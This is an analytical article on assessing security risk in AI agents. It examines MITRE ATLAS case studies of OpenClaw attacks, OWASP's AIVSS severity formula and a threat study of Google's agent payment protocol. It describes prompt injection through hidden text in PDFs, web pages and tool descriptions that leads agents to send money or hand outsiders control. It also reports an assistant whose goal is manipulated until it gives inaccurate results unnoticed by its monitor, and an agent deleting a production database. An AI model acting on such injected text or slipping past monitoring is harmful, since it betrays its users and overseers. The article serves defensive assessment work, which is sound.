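OpenClaw's own community uses ATLAS much as a node-by-node assessor would. OpenClaw's draft *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* divides the platform into components such as the agent, the gateway that routes its messages, and the skill registry. Another copy, OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework*, lists six data flows between components, with the protection on each, and matches individual threats to ATLAS techniques. For example, it lists an attacker's scan of the internet for exposed gateways under Active Scanning.

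Tracing an attack along the data flows can expose gaps in such a table that an assessor might miss by only checking that each flow has some protection. For the flow in which the agent fetches web pages, the table lists SSRF blocking, which prevents an attacker from steering the agent's requests to private network addresses. It does nothing about hostile text on an ordinary web page, which was all HiddenLayer's attack needed.

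The attack on the invoice agent has three steps. A stranger's PDF arrives at node 1 (initial access). The model follows instructions hidden in the PDF at node 2 or later (indirect prompt injection). The agent then calls the payment tool at node 5 and sends the money (AI Agent Tool Invocation). The assessor can check whether there is a control between each step and the next.

ATLAS also provides some evidence that the second step can happen, because HiddenLayer's attack on Claude used a PDF as well. But HiddenLayer ran the attack in October 2024, on an older agent that could run system commands. The attack shows that the route exists, but it is weak evidence of how often a current model with a payment tool would follow such an instruction.

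ATLAS doesn't score risk. Its technique entries have a maturity grade but no rating for severity or likelihood, and it gives no method for calculating the risk of a whole path. Of the four OpenClaw attacks, the one-click takeover has a CVE number, the public identifier for a known software flaw. Conscia, a security provider, reports a CVSS score of 8.8 for it, in the High band. PromptRiskDB shows no linked CVE for the exposed interfaces or for HiddenLayer's attack, probably because they depend on poor configuration and on the model's behaviour. Yet HiddenLayer's attack is no less harmful than the takeover, since it gives an outsider lasting control of the agent. An assessor who took severities only from published CVSS scores would rank the takeover, which OpenClaw has since patched, but omit the exposed interfaces and HiddenLayer's attack.

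ATLAS does not cover accidents, because each of its tactics describes an adversary's goal. If an attacker makes an agent wipe a database, the attack falls under Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation. ATLAS has no entry for the Replit agent that deleted a production database without any attacker, or for an invoice agent that pays twice because the bank's interface is slow. An assessor has to take those cases from a list of failures instead.

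### Whether a common technique is a likely one

MITRE suggests in the OpenClaw investigation that defenders treat attack maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood", and the title of Sundar's post goes further, calling the techniques the "likeliest". Maturity is a reasonable guide to what to read about first, because a method that criminals have used deserves attention before one that has worked only in a laboratory. It is a much weaker guide to how likely an attack is on a particular workflow, largely because of how cases get into ATLAS.

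MITRE divides its case studies into incidents and exercises, and all four OpenClaw cases in the July data file are exercises. O'Reilly carried out two of them, and DepthFirst and HiddenLayer carried out one each. The "common" techniques are therefore the ones that three parties chose to try, within ten days, on a product anyone can download and test for free. The cases are useful evidence of OpenClaw's weaknesses, but they reveal very little about which techniques criminals prefer.

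Readers can easily miss the distinction. The investigation's introduction refers to "critical incidents". Adversa AI, which has released a security tool for OpenClaw, describes "four confirmed attack cases" in *OpenClaw attacks* (2026). Oeltjenbruns labels HiddenLayer's exercise an incident in *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, a machine-readable diagram of the attack.

A longer run of cases points to the same problem. The 13 consecutive case studies from AML.CS0042 to AML.CS0054, which MITRE added between December 2025 and March 2026, comprise eight exercises and five incidents. Seven of the exercises involve prompt injection, if O'Reilly's typing into an exposed chat window counts. None of the incidents involves a prompt injection that is known to have worked:

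- In one, malware used a language model to generate its commands. In a second, malware used an OpenAI service as a hidden channel to fetch the attacker's commands and send back the results.
- In another, malware contained a prompt injection aimed at AI-based detectors, but Check Point Research found that it had no effect on the models it tested.
- The destructive instructions in Amazon's coding assistant never ran, because of a syntax error.
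- In the last, somebody published a fake MCP tool for the email service Postmark that secretly copied every message to its author. That needed ordinary malicious code and no deception of the model.

Thirteen cases are too few to establish what attackers do, and the pattern has at least two possible explanations. Criminals may find conventional methods cheaper and more reliable, or successful prompt injections may leave little trace and their victims may keep quiet. An assessor who accepts the first explanation would lower their estimate of the likelihood of prompt injection, while one who accepts the second would keep it high. The case studies don't show which explanation is right.

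NIST distinguishes the chance that somebody attempts an attack from the chance that an attempt does harm. An exercise is mainly evidence of the second, and tends to overstate it, since researchers choose the target and seldom publish failed attempts. An incident proves that somebody attempted an attack, but a single incident is enough for the grade Realized, so a technique that one criminal tried once gets the same grade as one that thousands use daily. Neither exercises nor incidents come with the total number of attempts or of systems at risk, which an assessor would need to calculate a rate.

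In February, MITRE reported that O'Reilly's poisoned skill had more than 4,000 downloads in an hour. Its July data file instead lists 16 users who downloaded and ran the skill in its first eight hours. The two numbers are compatible if the first comes from a download counter that O'Reilly inflated to make the skill look trustworthy, as MITRE's wording suggests. Only the second number measures how many people the attack reached.

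Better evidence exists for skills. Conscia reports that a criminal campaign placed 341 malicious skills in ClawHub, 12% of the registry, which implies a total of about 2,800. The campaign confirms that the danger shown by O'Reilly's exercise is real. The 12% figure isn't the chance that a given user installs a malicious skill, since people don't choose skills at random.

Some attacks also go unreported. Researchers can study OpenClaw because its code is public and its control panels turn up in internet searches, but they can't see inside an accounts department's payment workflow. A company that loses money to a doctored invoice also has good reasons not to publish the details. A technique that works mainly against private business systems could therefore be common but hardly appear in ATLAS.

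An assessor can correct for some of this by starting from the conditions that each technique requires. The original invoice agent keeps no memory between runs, so nobody can poison its long-term memory, however often that technique appears in case studies. It loads no skills from a public registry and can't run system commands, which rules out the poisoned skill and the final step of the one-click takeover. Indirect prompt injection still applies because the agent reads PDFs from strangers and can send money. How likely an injection is to succeed depends on the model and the agent's controls. The company can measure this by sending test invoices with hidden instructions to a copy of the agent that isn't connected to the bank.

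## AIVSS: OWASP's severity score for agent vulnerabilities

An assessor can use ATLAS to find the attacks that could reach an agent, but needs a measure of severity to choose which flaw to fix first. With OWASP's AIVSS, the assessor starts from the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score, raises it according to what the agent can do, and lowers the result if the company has effective defences.

The latest version of AIVSS appears to be 0.8, which Huang (2026) announced on March 19, 2026, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP says this version incorporates more than 1,000 public comments on version 0.5 and updates the scoring model. Some researchers still use version 0.5, which averages the CVSS score with the sum of the agent factors. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an August study of a payment protocol for agents, uses it to score threats. The two versions can give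 the same flaw very different scores, so an AIVSS score is hard to interpret without its version number.

### The ten amplification factors

OWASP raises a vulnerability's severity score partly because an agent can chain several flaws to reach a goal and can turn text in a message into a command on another system. It bases the increase on ten capabilities and characteristics of agents, which it calls amplification factors. The assessor rates each factor 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present.

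| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: acting without a person's approval | Never | Only in sandboxes or on non-critical tasks | In production or critical systems |
| Tools: breadth and power of outside tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful, such as cloud or database control |
| Language: control through ordinary language | Structured inputs only | For questions and retrieval, not for actions | Prompts directly drive planning and tool use |
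| Context: use of surroundings to decide | None | A few narrow signals, such as the user's location | Broad signals drive the agent's own decisions |
| Non-determinism: variation that can change the outcome | Fixed rules or a fixed random seed | Limited variation and strict guardrails | High variation and weak guardrails |
| Opacity: difficulty of tracing decisions | Complete, traceable logs | Partial logs | No way to trace why the agent acted |
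| Persistence: memory | None | Within one session | Across sessions |
| Identity: changes of role while running | One fixed account | Limited changes, such as one role per tool | Can take on roles freely or cross between customers' systems |
| Multi-agent: coordination with others | Works alone | One or two known agents | Complex groups or swarms |
| Self-modification: changes to itself | None | Its own prompts or settings only | Its tools or control flow, or it can write and run code |

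The criteria leave plenty to the assessor's judgement. The tools factor, for instance, combines breadth with power. An agent whose only tool can send money to any account has little breadth but a lot of power, and the assessor has to decide which matters more.

None of the ten factors measures how often an attack succeeds, so AIVSS, like CVSS, has difficulty scoring attacks that work only some of the time. OWASP says agents' variable behaviour calls for a shift from exploitability to probability, but the formula has no term for probability. *SkillVetBench* criticizes CVSS for having no metric for how easily a prompt can hijack an agent. AIVSS also lacks this metric, and it has no factor for reversibility.

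### From the factors to a score

The assessor adds the ten ratings to get a factor sum between 0 and 10, and then makes two calculations:

- uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The assessor rounds the result to the nearest tenth and rates it using the CVSS severity bands. OWASP accepts only CVSS 4.0 scores as inputs because version 3.1 has a different structure.

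The uplift adds part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. A flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 has a gap of 2. If the agent's factor sum is 5 and the threat multiplier is 0.97, the uplift is 48.5% of that gap, or 0.97. The new score rounds to 9.0, just enough to move the flaw from High to Critical, as in OWASP's SQL injection example.

The AIVSS formula adds the most points to the mildest flaws. A flaw scored 2.1 can gain up to 7.9 points, while one scored 9.4 can gain only 0.6. OWASP calls agent capabilities "force multipliers", but multiplication would add the most to the most severe flaws.

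The threat multiplier and the mitigation factor each have three possible values.

| Setting | Value | When it applies | Stated reason for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat multiplier | 1.00 | Attackers are already exploiting the flaw | The uplift applies in full |
| Threat multiplier | 0.97 (default) | Somebody has published a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough | A published attack on an agent is almost as dangerous as an active one |
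| Threat multiplier | 0.50 | The flaw is theoretical, with no known exploit | None |
| Mitigation factor | 1.00 (default) | Defences are absent or ineffective | Defences for agents are often incomplete, easy to bypass or untested |
| Mitigation factor | 0.83 | Defences are incomplete, unreliable or not tested against realistic attacks | None |
| Mitigation factor | 0.67 | Tests have shown that the defences work and that the company can enforce them consistently | No defence can remove all the risk that agents' unpredictable behaviour adds |

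OWASP gives two arguments for choosing 0.97, a value so close to 1. Many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language, so a criminal can copy a published one without compiling code. Attackers can also use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit, which shortens the time between disclosure and attack. The first argument fits prompt injection better than a tampered software library, but the second applies to both.

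The drop to 0.50 needs more explanation. It halves the uplift for any flaw that nobody has publicly exploited, which can affect the score more than the agent's own properties do. In OWASP's goal manipulation example, the score would fall from 7.1 to 4.7 if no exploit were known. A blog post with a working attack could therefore move the flaw from Medium to High, even though neither the agent nor the flaw had changed.

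### Two worked examples

In the tool misuse example, an attacker enters malicious instructions into an agent that anyone on the internet can use. The agent, which has tools to generate and run code inside the company, follows the instructions and infects internal systems. OWASP gives the most severe rating on every CVSS metric except user interaction, for a base score of 9.4. It rates persistence and self-modification at 0.5 and the other eight factors at 1, for a factor sum of 9.0.

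- uplift = (10 − 9.4) × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.52
- score = (9.4 + 0.52) × 1.00 = 9.92, which rounds to 9.9

The agent's ten factors together add half a point to the flaw's score, which stays in the Critical band. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so the factors don't change this flaw's priority.

In the goal manipulation example, an attacker talks to a long-running online assistant and gradually changes its goal, until the assistant gives inaccurate results without alerting the monitoring system. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack takes skill and does limited harm. OWASP rates tools, identity and multi-agent interaction at 0. It rates autonomy at 0.5, because the attacker has to keep the conversation going, and the other six factors at 1, which gives a factor sum of 6.5.

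- uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98
- score = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The uplift raises the flaw from Low to High and accounts for more than two thirds of its score. OWASP takes a large uplift as a sign that the agent's set-up is the main source of risk. It advises companies in this position to give the agent less autonomy, fewer tools, a shorter memory and more human oversight, instead of concentrating on the flaw. This is sensible in general, but restricting tools would not help with an assistant that has none.

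The CVSS score in this example also looks doubtful. OWASP rates user interaction as "active" because the attacker must take part in a dialogue, but this metric covers only people other than the attacker. If nobody else has to do anything, the correct value is "none", and the base score should be higher than 2.1.

### All ten examples

OWASP works through one scenario for each of its ten core risks, always with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and a mitigation factor of 1.00.

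| Example | CVSS score | Factor sum | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | 9.4 Critical | 9.5 | 10.0 Critical |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 Critical | 9.0 | 9.9 Critical |
| Supply chain | 9.3 Critical | 6.5 | 9.7 Critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7 High | 8.0 | 9.7 Critical |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 High | 7.5 | 9.3 Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 High | 8.0 | 9.4 Critical |
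| Interaction with critical systems | 6.9 Medium | 7.5 | 9.2 Critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 Medium | 7.5 | 8.9 High |
| Untraceability | 5.3 Medium | 6.5 | 8.3 High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 Low | 6.5 | 7.1 High |

The CVSS scores fall in all four severity bands, but the AIVSS scores fall only in the top two. A security team that used AIVSS to decide what to fix first would have seven Critical findings, compared with three under CVSS.

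The examples also leave it unclear what the factors describe. On the rating scale, 0 means the agent lacks a characteristic, so a factor should describe the agent. In the supply chain example, however, OWASP rates language at 0 because the attack works through code, whatever language the agent understands. In the identity impersonation example, an attacker uses a deepfake to extort money from a chief executive, and several ratings describe the attacker's deepfake system. Opacity gets a 1 because the deception is hard to detect, which is unrelated to whether the company can trace its own agent's decisions.

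### Four consequences of the arithmetic

OWASP doesn't state the four properties below. They follow from its formulas and examples by simple arithmetic.

**With equal settings, AIVSS ranks flaws in the same order as CVSS.** Let *k* stand for the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. The formula then becomes:

AIVSS score = (10*k* + CVSS score × (1 − *k*)) × mitigation factor

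If two flaws have the same *k* and mitigation factor, the one with the higher CVSS score can't get a lower AIVSS score. They can still tie because of rounding, or because *k* is 1, which gives them the same score whatever their CVSS scores.

This matters most for a company assessing a single agent. If the factors describe the agent, all of the agent's flaws have the same factor sum, and only differences in exploit maturity or mitigation can change their order. The factors can change the order only if the assessor rates them separately for each attack, as OWASP does in the supply chain example.

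OWASP says that amplification "can significantly reshuffle the rank order" of findings, which is true with different agents, but in the ten examples it reverses the order of only one pair of flaws with different CVSS scores. Identity impersonation starts above cascading failures, at 7.4 against 7.1, and ends below it, at 9.3 against 9.4. Both end up rated Critical, so the change makes no difference under OWASP's rule.

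**A flaw that does no harm can still get a Medium score.** CVSS gives a score of 0 to a flaw with no impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. With a factor sum of 6.5 and the default settings, AIVSS raises that 0 to 6.3. An assessor would probably leave such a flaw off the list, but OWASP's report format accepts a CVSS score of 0.

The same arithmetic largely explains why all ten examples are rated High or Critical. With a factor sum of 7.5, the lowest possible score under the default settings is 7.3, which is High. Seven of the ten examples have a factor sum of at least 7.5, so they would be High or Critical whatever their CVSS scores. The other three have a factor sum of 6.5, at which a CVSS score of 1.8 is enough for a High rating.

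OWASP warns that patching a flaw "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk" unless the company also constrains the agent. This is true of the score. If the company in the goal manipulation example reduced the CVSS score from 2.1 to 0, the AIVSS score would fall only from 7.1 to 6.3. But a patch that completely removes a flaw also removes its risk, whatever the agent can do. The warning makes more sense for weaknesses that nobody knows how to patch fully, such as a model's tendency to follow hostile text.

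**Strong mitigation caps every score at 6.7**, so no flaw can be rated High or Critical. OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor", but the mitigation factor multiplies the whole sum, including the CVSS score. Strong mitigation has a factor of 0.67, which reduces the maximum score of 10 to 6.7. Partial mitigation caps the score at 8.3, which rules out Critical.

Strong mitigation would reduce the score in the tool misuse example from 9.9 to 6.6, well below the CVSS score of 9.4 that is supposed to be the floor. It would reduce the score in the goal manipulation example from 7.1 to 4.7, which is still more than twice the CVSS score. OWASP justifies the mitigation factor of 0.67 by the risk that agent factors contribute, but that reasoning would fit better if the mitigation factor applied only to the uplift. The tool misuse score would then be 9.8, still above its CVSS score.

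OWASP describes 0.67 as provisional. The project's members agreed on it while designing the framework and plan to adjust it once organisations report how well their defences work. Until then, a company that claims strong mitigation lowers its score by a third based on an expert guess, so the claim deserves at least as much checking as the CVSS score.

**Half a point on one factor can change the severity band.** In the goal manipulation example, OWASP rates self-modification at 1 because the assistant updates its own goal during the conversation. Under the criteria, only agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code, get a 1. An agent that can change only its own prompts or settings gets 0.5, which seems to fit an assistant without tools better. That rating would lower the factor sum to 6.0 and the score to 6.7, making the flaw Medium instead of High.

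The agent in the tool misuse example can generate and run code, yet OWASP rates its self-modification at 0.5. Under a literal reading of the criteria, the two ratings should be swapped. Raising the tool misuse rating to 1 would increase that example's score only from 9.9 to 10.0, because a severe flaw leaves little room for the uplift.

The example about critical systems has a similar weakness. Malware feeds false data to an agent that runs a city's water treatment, and the agent shuts off the supply. OWASP rates self-modification at 1 because the agent overrides its safety configuration, and multi-agent interaction at 1 because it coordinates with pumps and other equipment. But overriding settings merits 0.5 under the criteria, and the equipment is not a swarm of agents. If both ratings were 0.5, the score would fall from 9.2 to 8.9, which would lower the severity from Critical to High.

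OWASP treats the scores as ordinal and rules out averaging them, but it says that a difference across a band boundary, such as 6.8 against 7.2, is meaningful and that assessors should act on it. Yet two careful assessors could easily differ by half a point on a single factor. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1, that changes the result by 0.38, almost as much as the 0.4 between 6.8 and 7.2.

Ignoring decimals therefore doesn't remove the problem near a boundary, and the band can matter in practice. OWASP recommends that a committee use AIVSS scores and its own judgement to classify each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk, and the class determines how much testing the agent needs before release. A committee given a score of 7.1 should at least ask which ratings the assessor was unsure of. To complement the scores, OWASP is also drafting guidance for agents based on SSVC, which uses decision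 trees to choose a response.

The warning about averages also applies to the formula, because taking a percentage of the gap treats the ordinal CVSS score as a quantity.

### The invoice agent's score

Suppose an assessor gives the invoice agent's vulnerability to hidden text in PDFs a CVSS score of 8.0. The agent pays suppliers without approval (autonomy 1), can send money to any account (tools 1) and may act on text in an email (language 1). It has no guardrails on its decisions (non-determinism 1). It uses a narrow set of information, keeps partial logs and remembers only the current run, so context, opacity and persistence each get 0.5. It has one fixed account, works alone and can't change itself, so the other three factors get 0. The factors add up to 5.5, which raises the score from 8.0 to 9.1, or Critical.

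Now the company has a clerk approve every payment. The assessor can record this as a reduction in autonomy from 1 to 0, as a mitigation, or as both.

| How the assessor records the clerk | Factor sum | Mitigation factor | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.5 | 1.00 | 9.1 Critical |
| Lower autonomy | 4.5 | 1.00 | 8.9 High |
| Partial mitigation | 5.5 | 0.83 | 7.5 High |
| Lower autonomy and partial mitigation | 4.5 | 0.83 | 7.4 High |
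| Lower autonomy and strong mitigation | 4.5 | 0.67 | 5.9 Medium |

The clerk does the same work in the last four rows, but the score ranges from 8.9 to 5.9. OWASP has no rule against counting one safeguard twice, and this can happen with factors other than autonomy. Tight limits on tools and strict guardrails each reduce a factor's rating, and both are also mitigations.

If the assessor records the clerk only as lower autonomy, the score drops by just 0.2 points, which seems far too little for a check that could stop most fraudulent payments. Calling the clerk a strong mitigation could be too generous, because a busy clerk may approve whatever the agent drafts. Under OWASP's definitions, the clerk is a partial mitigation until the company has tested the check against realistic fraud. An assessor who compares several designs should count each safeguard once, in the same part of the score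 for every design, and record which part that is.

### The contributor survey and the equal weights

The formula gives all ten amplification factors the same weight. In December 2025 the project surveyed its contributors, but they ranked the ten core risks, not the factors, so the survey isn't evidence for or against counting autonomy more than memory. OWASP calls the respondents a broad set of experts but doesn't say how many there were or who they were.

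The respondents ranked access control violation, goal manipulation and insecure interaction with critical systems near the top. They placed orchestration, tool misuse and memory manipulation in the upper middle, followed by supply chain risk and identity impersonation. Untraceability and cascading failures came lowest. OWASP suggests that respondents ranked these two low because they saw them as consequences of earlier failures, not because they thought them harmless.

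The survey's order is quite different from that of the worked examples. Goal manipulation is near the top of the survey but has the lowest AIVSS score, 7.1, while cascading failures are near the bottom but score 9.4. The results are compatible because each AIVSS score is for a single invented scenario, while the survey respondents judged whole categories. But the summary table in the AIVSS document lists the scores by category, so a hurried reader could take 7.1 as the severity of goal manipulation in general.

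The average ratings of the ten risks were close together, with the highest and lowest 31% of the possible range apart. OWASP takes this as support for treating the risks as closely connected and for "a weighted, multi-factor scoring approach". But averages can also be close because respondents disagree. If half of them rank a risk first and the other half rank it last, its average falls in the middle. Without the individual answers, nobody outside the project can tell whether respondents agreed that the risks are similar or disagreed about which is worst.

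The survey doesn't change any score, and OWASP says it isn't meant to replace the scoring method. The formula adds the factors without weighting them. The AIVSS document includes a table of the factors that matter most for each risk, but only as a guide for assessors. For tool misuse, the table lists autonomy, tools and language, though the other seven factors count just as much in the score.

Equal weights are easy to understand and may be reasonable when there is no evidence for unequal ones, but they produce odd results for some agents. Giving the invoice agent a long-term memory would raise its persistence rating from 0.5 to 1. That would add exactly as much to its score as letting it make real payments without approval when it could previously do so only in a sandbox.

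## A payment protocol for agents, scored across five architectures

OWASP invented all ten of its worked examples, so they can't show how AIVSS performs on a real design. *Beyond the Mandate*, a paper from Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit, is closer to such a test. The researchers found 48 threats to version 0.2 of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets an AI agent shop for its user. They scored each threat separately for the different ways of deploying the protocol, and had eight other people repeat some of the ratings.

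### How AP2 authorises a payment

The invoice agent can pay a supplier because it has access to the bank's interface. AP2 also requires evidence that a person authorised the purchase, provided by two digitally signed documents called mandates. The checkout mandate gives the merchant evidence that the user agreed to buy a particular cart, and the payment mandate gives the payment companies evidence that the user agreed to pay for it. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the merchant-signed checkout, so nobody can use the payment mandate for a different purchase. A user who is present approves both mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. A user who will be away approves "open" mandates in advance, with limits such as a maximum price, and the agent later signs the final ones. Google added this second mode in version 0.2, in April 2026.

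The signatures protect a mandate only once it exists. Before that, the agent reads product descriptions, messages from the merchant's agent and tool results, and AP2 signs none of these. An attacker who influences them may obtain a valid signature on a purchase the user didn't want.

The researchers divide a transaction into five phases:

1. Preparation: the parties set up their identities, keys and network addresses.
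2. Context formation: the agent fills the cart, and the merchant signs the checkout.
3. Authorisation: the user signs the mandates, or the agent signs them within the user's limits.
4. Verification: the merchant and the payment companies check the mandates, and the money moves.
5. Retention: the parties keep records for audits and disputes.

The order changes when the user is away, because the user signs the open mandates before the agent fills the cart.

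### Five ways to deploy it

Google leaves implementers to decide how many agents to use and how those agents reach their tools. The researchers define five architectures, A1 to A5, and count a design as a separate architecture only if it exposes a threat that the others don't. They therefore treat a marketplace with shared tools as a combination of A4 and A5.

| Architecture | Set-up | What it adds for an attacker |
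|---|---|---|
| A1, single agents | One shopping agent and one merchant agent exchange messages, as in Google's samples | The baseline: hostile text can arrive in messages and other outside content |
| A2, separate tools | Each agent has its own MCP server, which provides its tools | Tool descriptions and tool results |
| A3, several agents | Each side is a team of specialised sub-agents | One bad sub-agent can mislead the rest |
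| A4, marketplace | One marketplace identity represents many sellers | The seller behind a purchase may be hidden |
| A5, shared tools | Both sides use the same MCP server | One compromised server can influence both sides |

### Finding the threats with MAESTRO

To find the threats, the researchers used MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, Outcome), a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides an agent system into seven layers, and an assessor looks for threats in each. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applies it to an agent that monitors a computer network, giving an example of every layer.

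| Layer | In the network-monitoring agent |
|---|---|
| L1, foundation models | The language model that interprets traffic patterns |
| L2, data operations | The pipelines that collect and filter network statistics |
| L3, agent frameworks | The planning logic that calls the detection and analysis modules |
| L4, deployment and infrastructure | The servers, interfaces and containers that run the agent |
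| L5, evaluation and observability | Performance logs and dashboards |
| L6, security and compliance | Authentication, access controls and audits |
| L7, agent ecosystem | Connections to human operators and other agents |

The researchers described each threat to AP2 using four types of attacker, 11 attack surfaces, 18 attacker capabilities and six goals. They recorded which architectures each threat applies to, then labelled the threats with MAESTRO layers.

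The labels depend partly on convention. Poisoned text in a product catalogue belongs to L1 because the attack works through the model's response to it, while poisoned text in a tool's description belongs to L7 because the attacker has changed the tool's metadata. The model follows hostile text in both cases, so an assessor shouldn't give much weight to the number of threats at each layer. Zambare and colleagues apply the labels even more loosely, filling the MAESTRO layer column in their summary of threats with terms such as "perception" and "planning", which are not among the seven layers.

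The researchers also sorted the 48 threats into five families by what goes wrong in the protocol. Ten threats change what a mandate means, nine attribute it to the wrong signer, and 13 corrupt the software or identities that the parties trust. Nine break the link between an authorisation and the transaction it was for, and seven leave gaps in the records. To avoid double counting, the researchers put a threat that causes several of these failures under the first one.

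To check the list for gaps, the researchers compared it with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to apply the older STRIDE checklist. They ran the tool once for each architecture, giving it a description of AP2 that left out MAESTRO's terms and their own findings. The runs produced 124 threat scenarios. A second language model then judged whether those scenarios covered each of the 48 threats, and the researchers checked every match by hand.

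| Family | Fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed meaning | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong signer | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Corrupted software or identities | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Broken link to the transaction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Gaps in records | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

STRIDE-GPT covered 32 of the 48 threats (67%) at least partly. Two outside annotators examined the other 16 and concluded, after settling one disagreement, that all were valid and distinct. A team that used only STRIDE-GPT would therefore probably miss some real threats, particularly gaps in records. The 67% may be too low, because the annotators did not receive the 124 scenarios and so couldn't catch a match that the judging model had overlooked. It may also be too high, because the tool worked from the same definitions of AP2's phases and security properties as the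 researchers did. There was only one run per architecture, so nobody knows how much the result would vary.

All 124 scenarios matched at least one of the 48 entries on the researchers' list. This is only weak evidence that the list is complete, because a general scenario can easily match one of that many entries, and both methods could have missed the same threat.

### Scoring two threats with version 0.5

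The researchers first gave each threat a CVSS 4.0 base score. They based the exploitability answers on the attacker's path: the least access the attacker needs, how many components they must compromise first, and whether success depends on timing or a privileged role. The attacker's goal determined the type of impact. Four of the six goals, including unauthorised payment, count as a loss of integrity. CVSS doesn't measure financial loss, so a theft of $5 could get the same score as a theft of $50,000.

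They then rated the ten agent factors. Under OWASP's checklist for version 0.5, each agent has one factor sum for all vulnerabilities, but OWASP's worked examples use a different sum for each risk. The researchers followed the examples and set stricter rules for two factors. Non-determinism counts only if a language model's decision helps the attack succeed, and self-modification counts only if the agent can change its own code, prompt, model settings, tools or policy while running.

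Version 0.5 combines the two numbers by averaging them:

- AIVSS 0.5 score = (CVSS score + factor sum) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

OWASP says it uses a plain average because the flaw and the agent around it are "considered equally important" and because a plain average is easy to understand. The researchers used OWASP's default threat multiplier, 0.97, for every threat and assumed that the deployment had no defences.

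Threat T-1 is context poisoning before signing. An attacker puts misleading text where the agent will read it, and the agent prepares a mandate that doesn't match the user's wishes. The CVSS score is 8.3. The attacker can work over the internet without an account, and needs the user only to shop as usual. The researchers gave the agent 1 point each for non-determinism, planning, contextual awareness and opacity, 0 for self-modification, and 0.5 for each of the other five factors, for a total of 6.5.

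- T-1 = (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 7.18, which rounds to 7.2 (High)

Threat T-31 is mandate replay, in which one authorisation pays for more than one purchase. Its CVSS score is 8.9. For a single agent, which can reuse the mandate only in sequence, the factor sum is 4.0. Several agents can reuse it at the same time, which raises the multi-agent factor from 0 to 1 and the sum to 5.0.

- T-31 with one agent = (8.9 + 4.0) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 6.26, which rounds to 6.3 (Medium)
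- T-31 with several agents = (8.9 + 5.0) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 6.74, which rounds to 6.7 (Medium)

Replay scores higher than context poisoning under CVSS but lower under AIVSS 0.5, because it depends less on the agent's own characteristics. That is a questionable reason to give replay lower priority, since the user loses the money in either attack.

Only eight of the 48 threats reach High in any architecture. T-1 narrowly does, and would have scored 6.9, or Medium, if the assessor had rated one factor half a point lower. Replay with several agents narrowly misses High. Half a point more on any factor would have raised it to 7.0. It would also reach 7.0 if criminals began to exploit it, because the threat multiplier would then rise to 1.00. The eight High threats are a useful place to start, but those just below the line deserve attention too.

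### The same threats under version 0.8

OWASP had replaced the average by the time the study appeared. In version 0.8 the factors can only raise the CVSS score, so the researchers' numbers give very different results in the newer formula.

| Threat | CVSS score | Factor sum | AIVSS 0.5 | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-1, context poisoning | 8.3 High | 6.5 | 7.2 High | 9.4 Critical |
| T-31, replay with one agent | 8.9 High | 4.0 | 6.3 Medium | 9.3 Critical |
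| T-31, replay with several agents | 8.9 High | 5.0 | 6.7 Medium | 9.4 Critical |

For T-1, the calculation is 8.3 + (10 − 8.3) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 9.37. These scores are illustrative, because OWASP changed the factors as well as the formula. Version 0.8 has no factor for planning, on which T-1 scored a full point, and has a new one for control through natural language, which the researchers did not rate. OWASP also rewrote the criteria for other factors. For example, an agent that can write to its own persistent memory gets a full point for self-modification under version 0.5, but version 0.8 reserves the full point for changes to tools, control flow or code.

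A proper assessment would therefore have to rate the factors again, which could change the decimals but probably not the severity bands. Under version 0.8, a factor sum of 4.0 is enough for a Critical rating when the CVSS score is 8.3, and a sum of 0.5 is enough when it is 8.9.

The versions differ so much because an average can lower a score. In OWASP's ten examples for version 0.5, the final score is lower than the CVSS score in eight cases, the same in one and higher in one. The clearest case is the supply chain example, in which an attacker takes over the whole host computer by tampering with a software library. The CVSS score is 9.3, but the factor sum is only 1.0 because the attack doesn't need the agent's abilities, so the AIVSS score is 5.0. OWASP wrote that the low sum "correctly moderates the very high CVSS score", but the attacker still controls the whole host.

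Version 0.8 fixes this, but it barely separates severe threats from one another. It puts all three results above within 0.1 of each other, whereas the average spreads them out enough to help a team decide what to fix first. Version 0.8 is also less sensitive to architecture when the flaw is severe. Moving from one agent to several adds about 0.5 to the replay score in version 0.5 but about 0.1 in version 0.8. Somebody comparing A1 with A3 in version 0.8 would hardly notice the difference, although agents that can spend the same authorisation simultaneously may do more damage before anyone stops them.

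### Whether other raters agree

A single rater produced all the scores in *Beyond the Mandate*. To test whether the scores depended on that rater, the researchers recruited eight participants from universities and industry and gave them the same instructions.

Each participant started with two practice examples, which didn't count. For each of 15 threats, they then answered the 11 CVSS questions and rated the ten factors. The researchers calculated the scores and severity bands from these responses, so any disagreement came from the participants' ratings.

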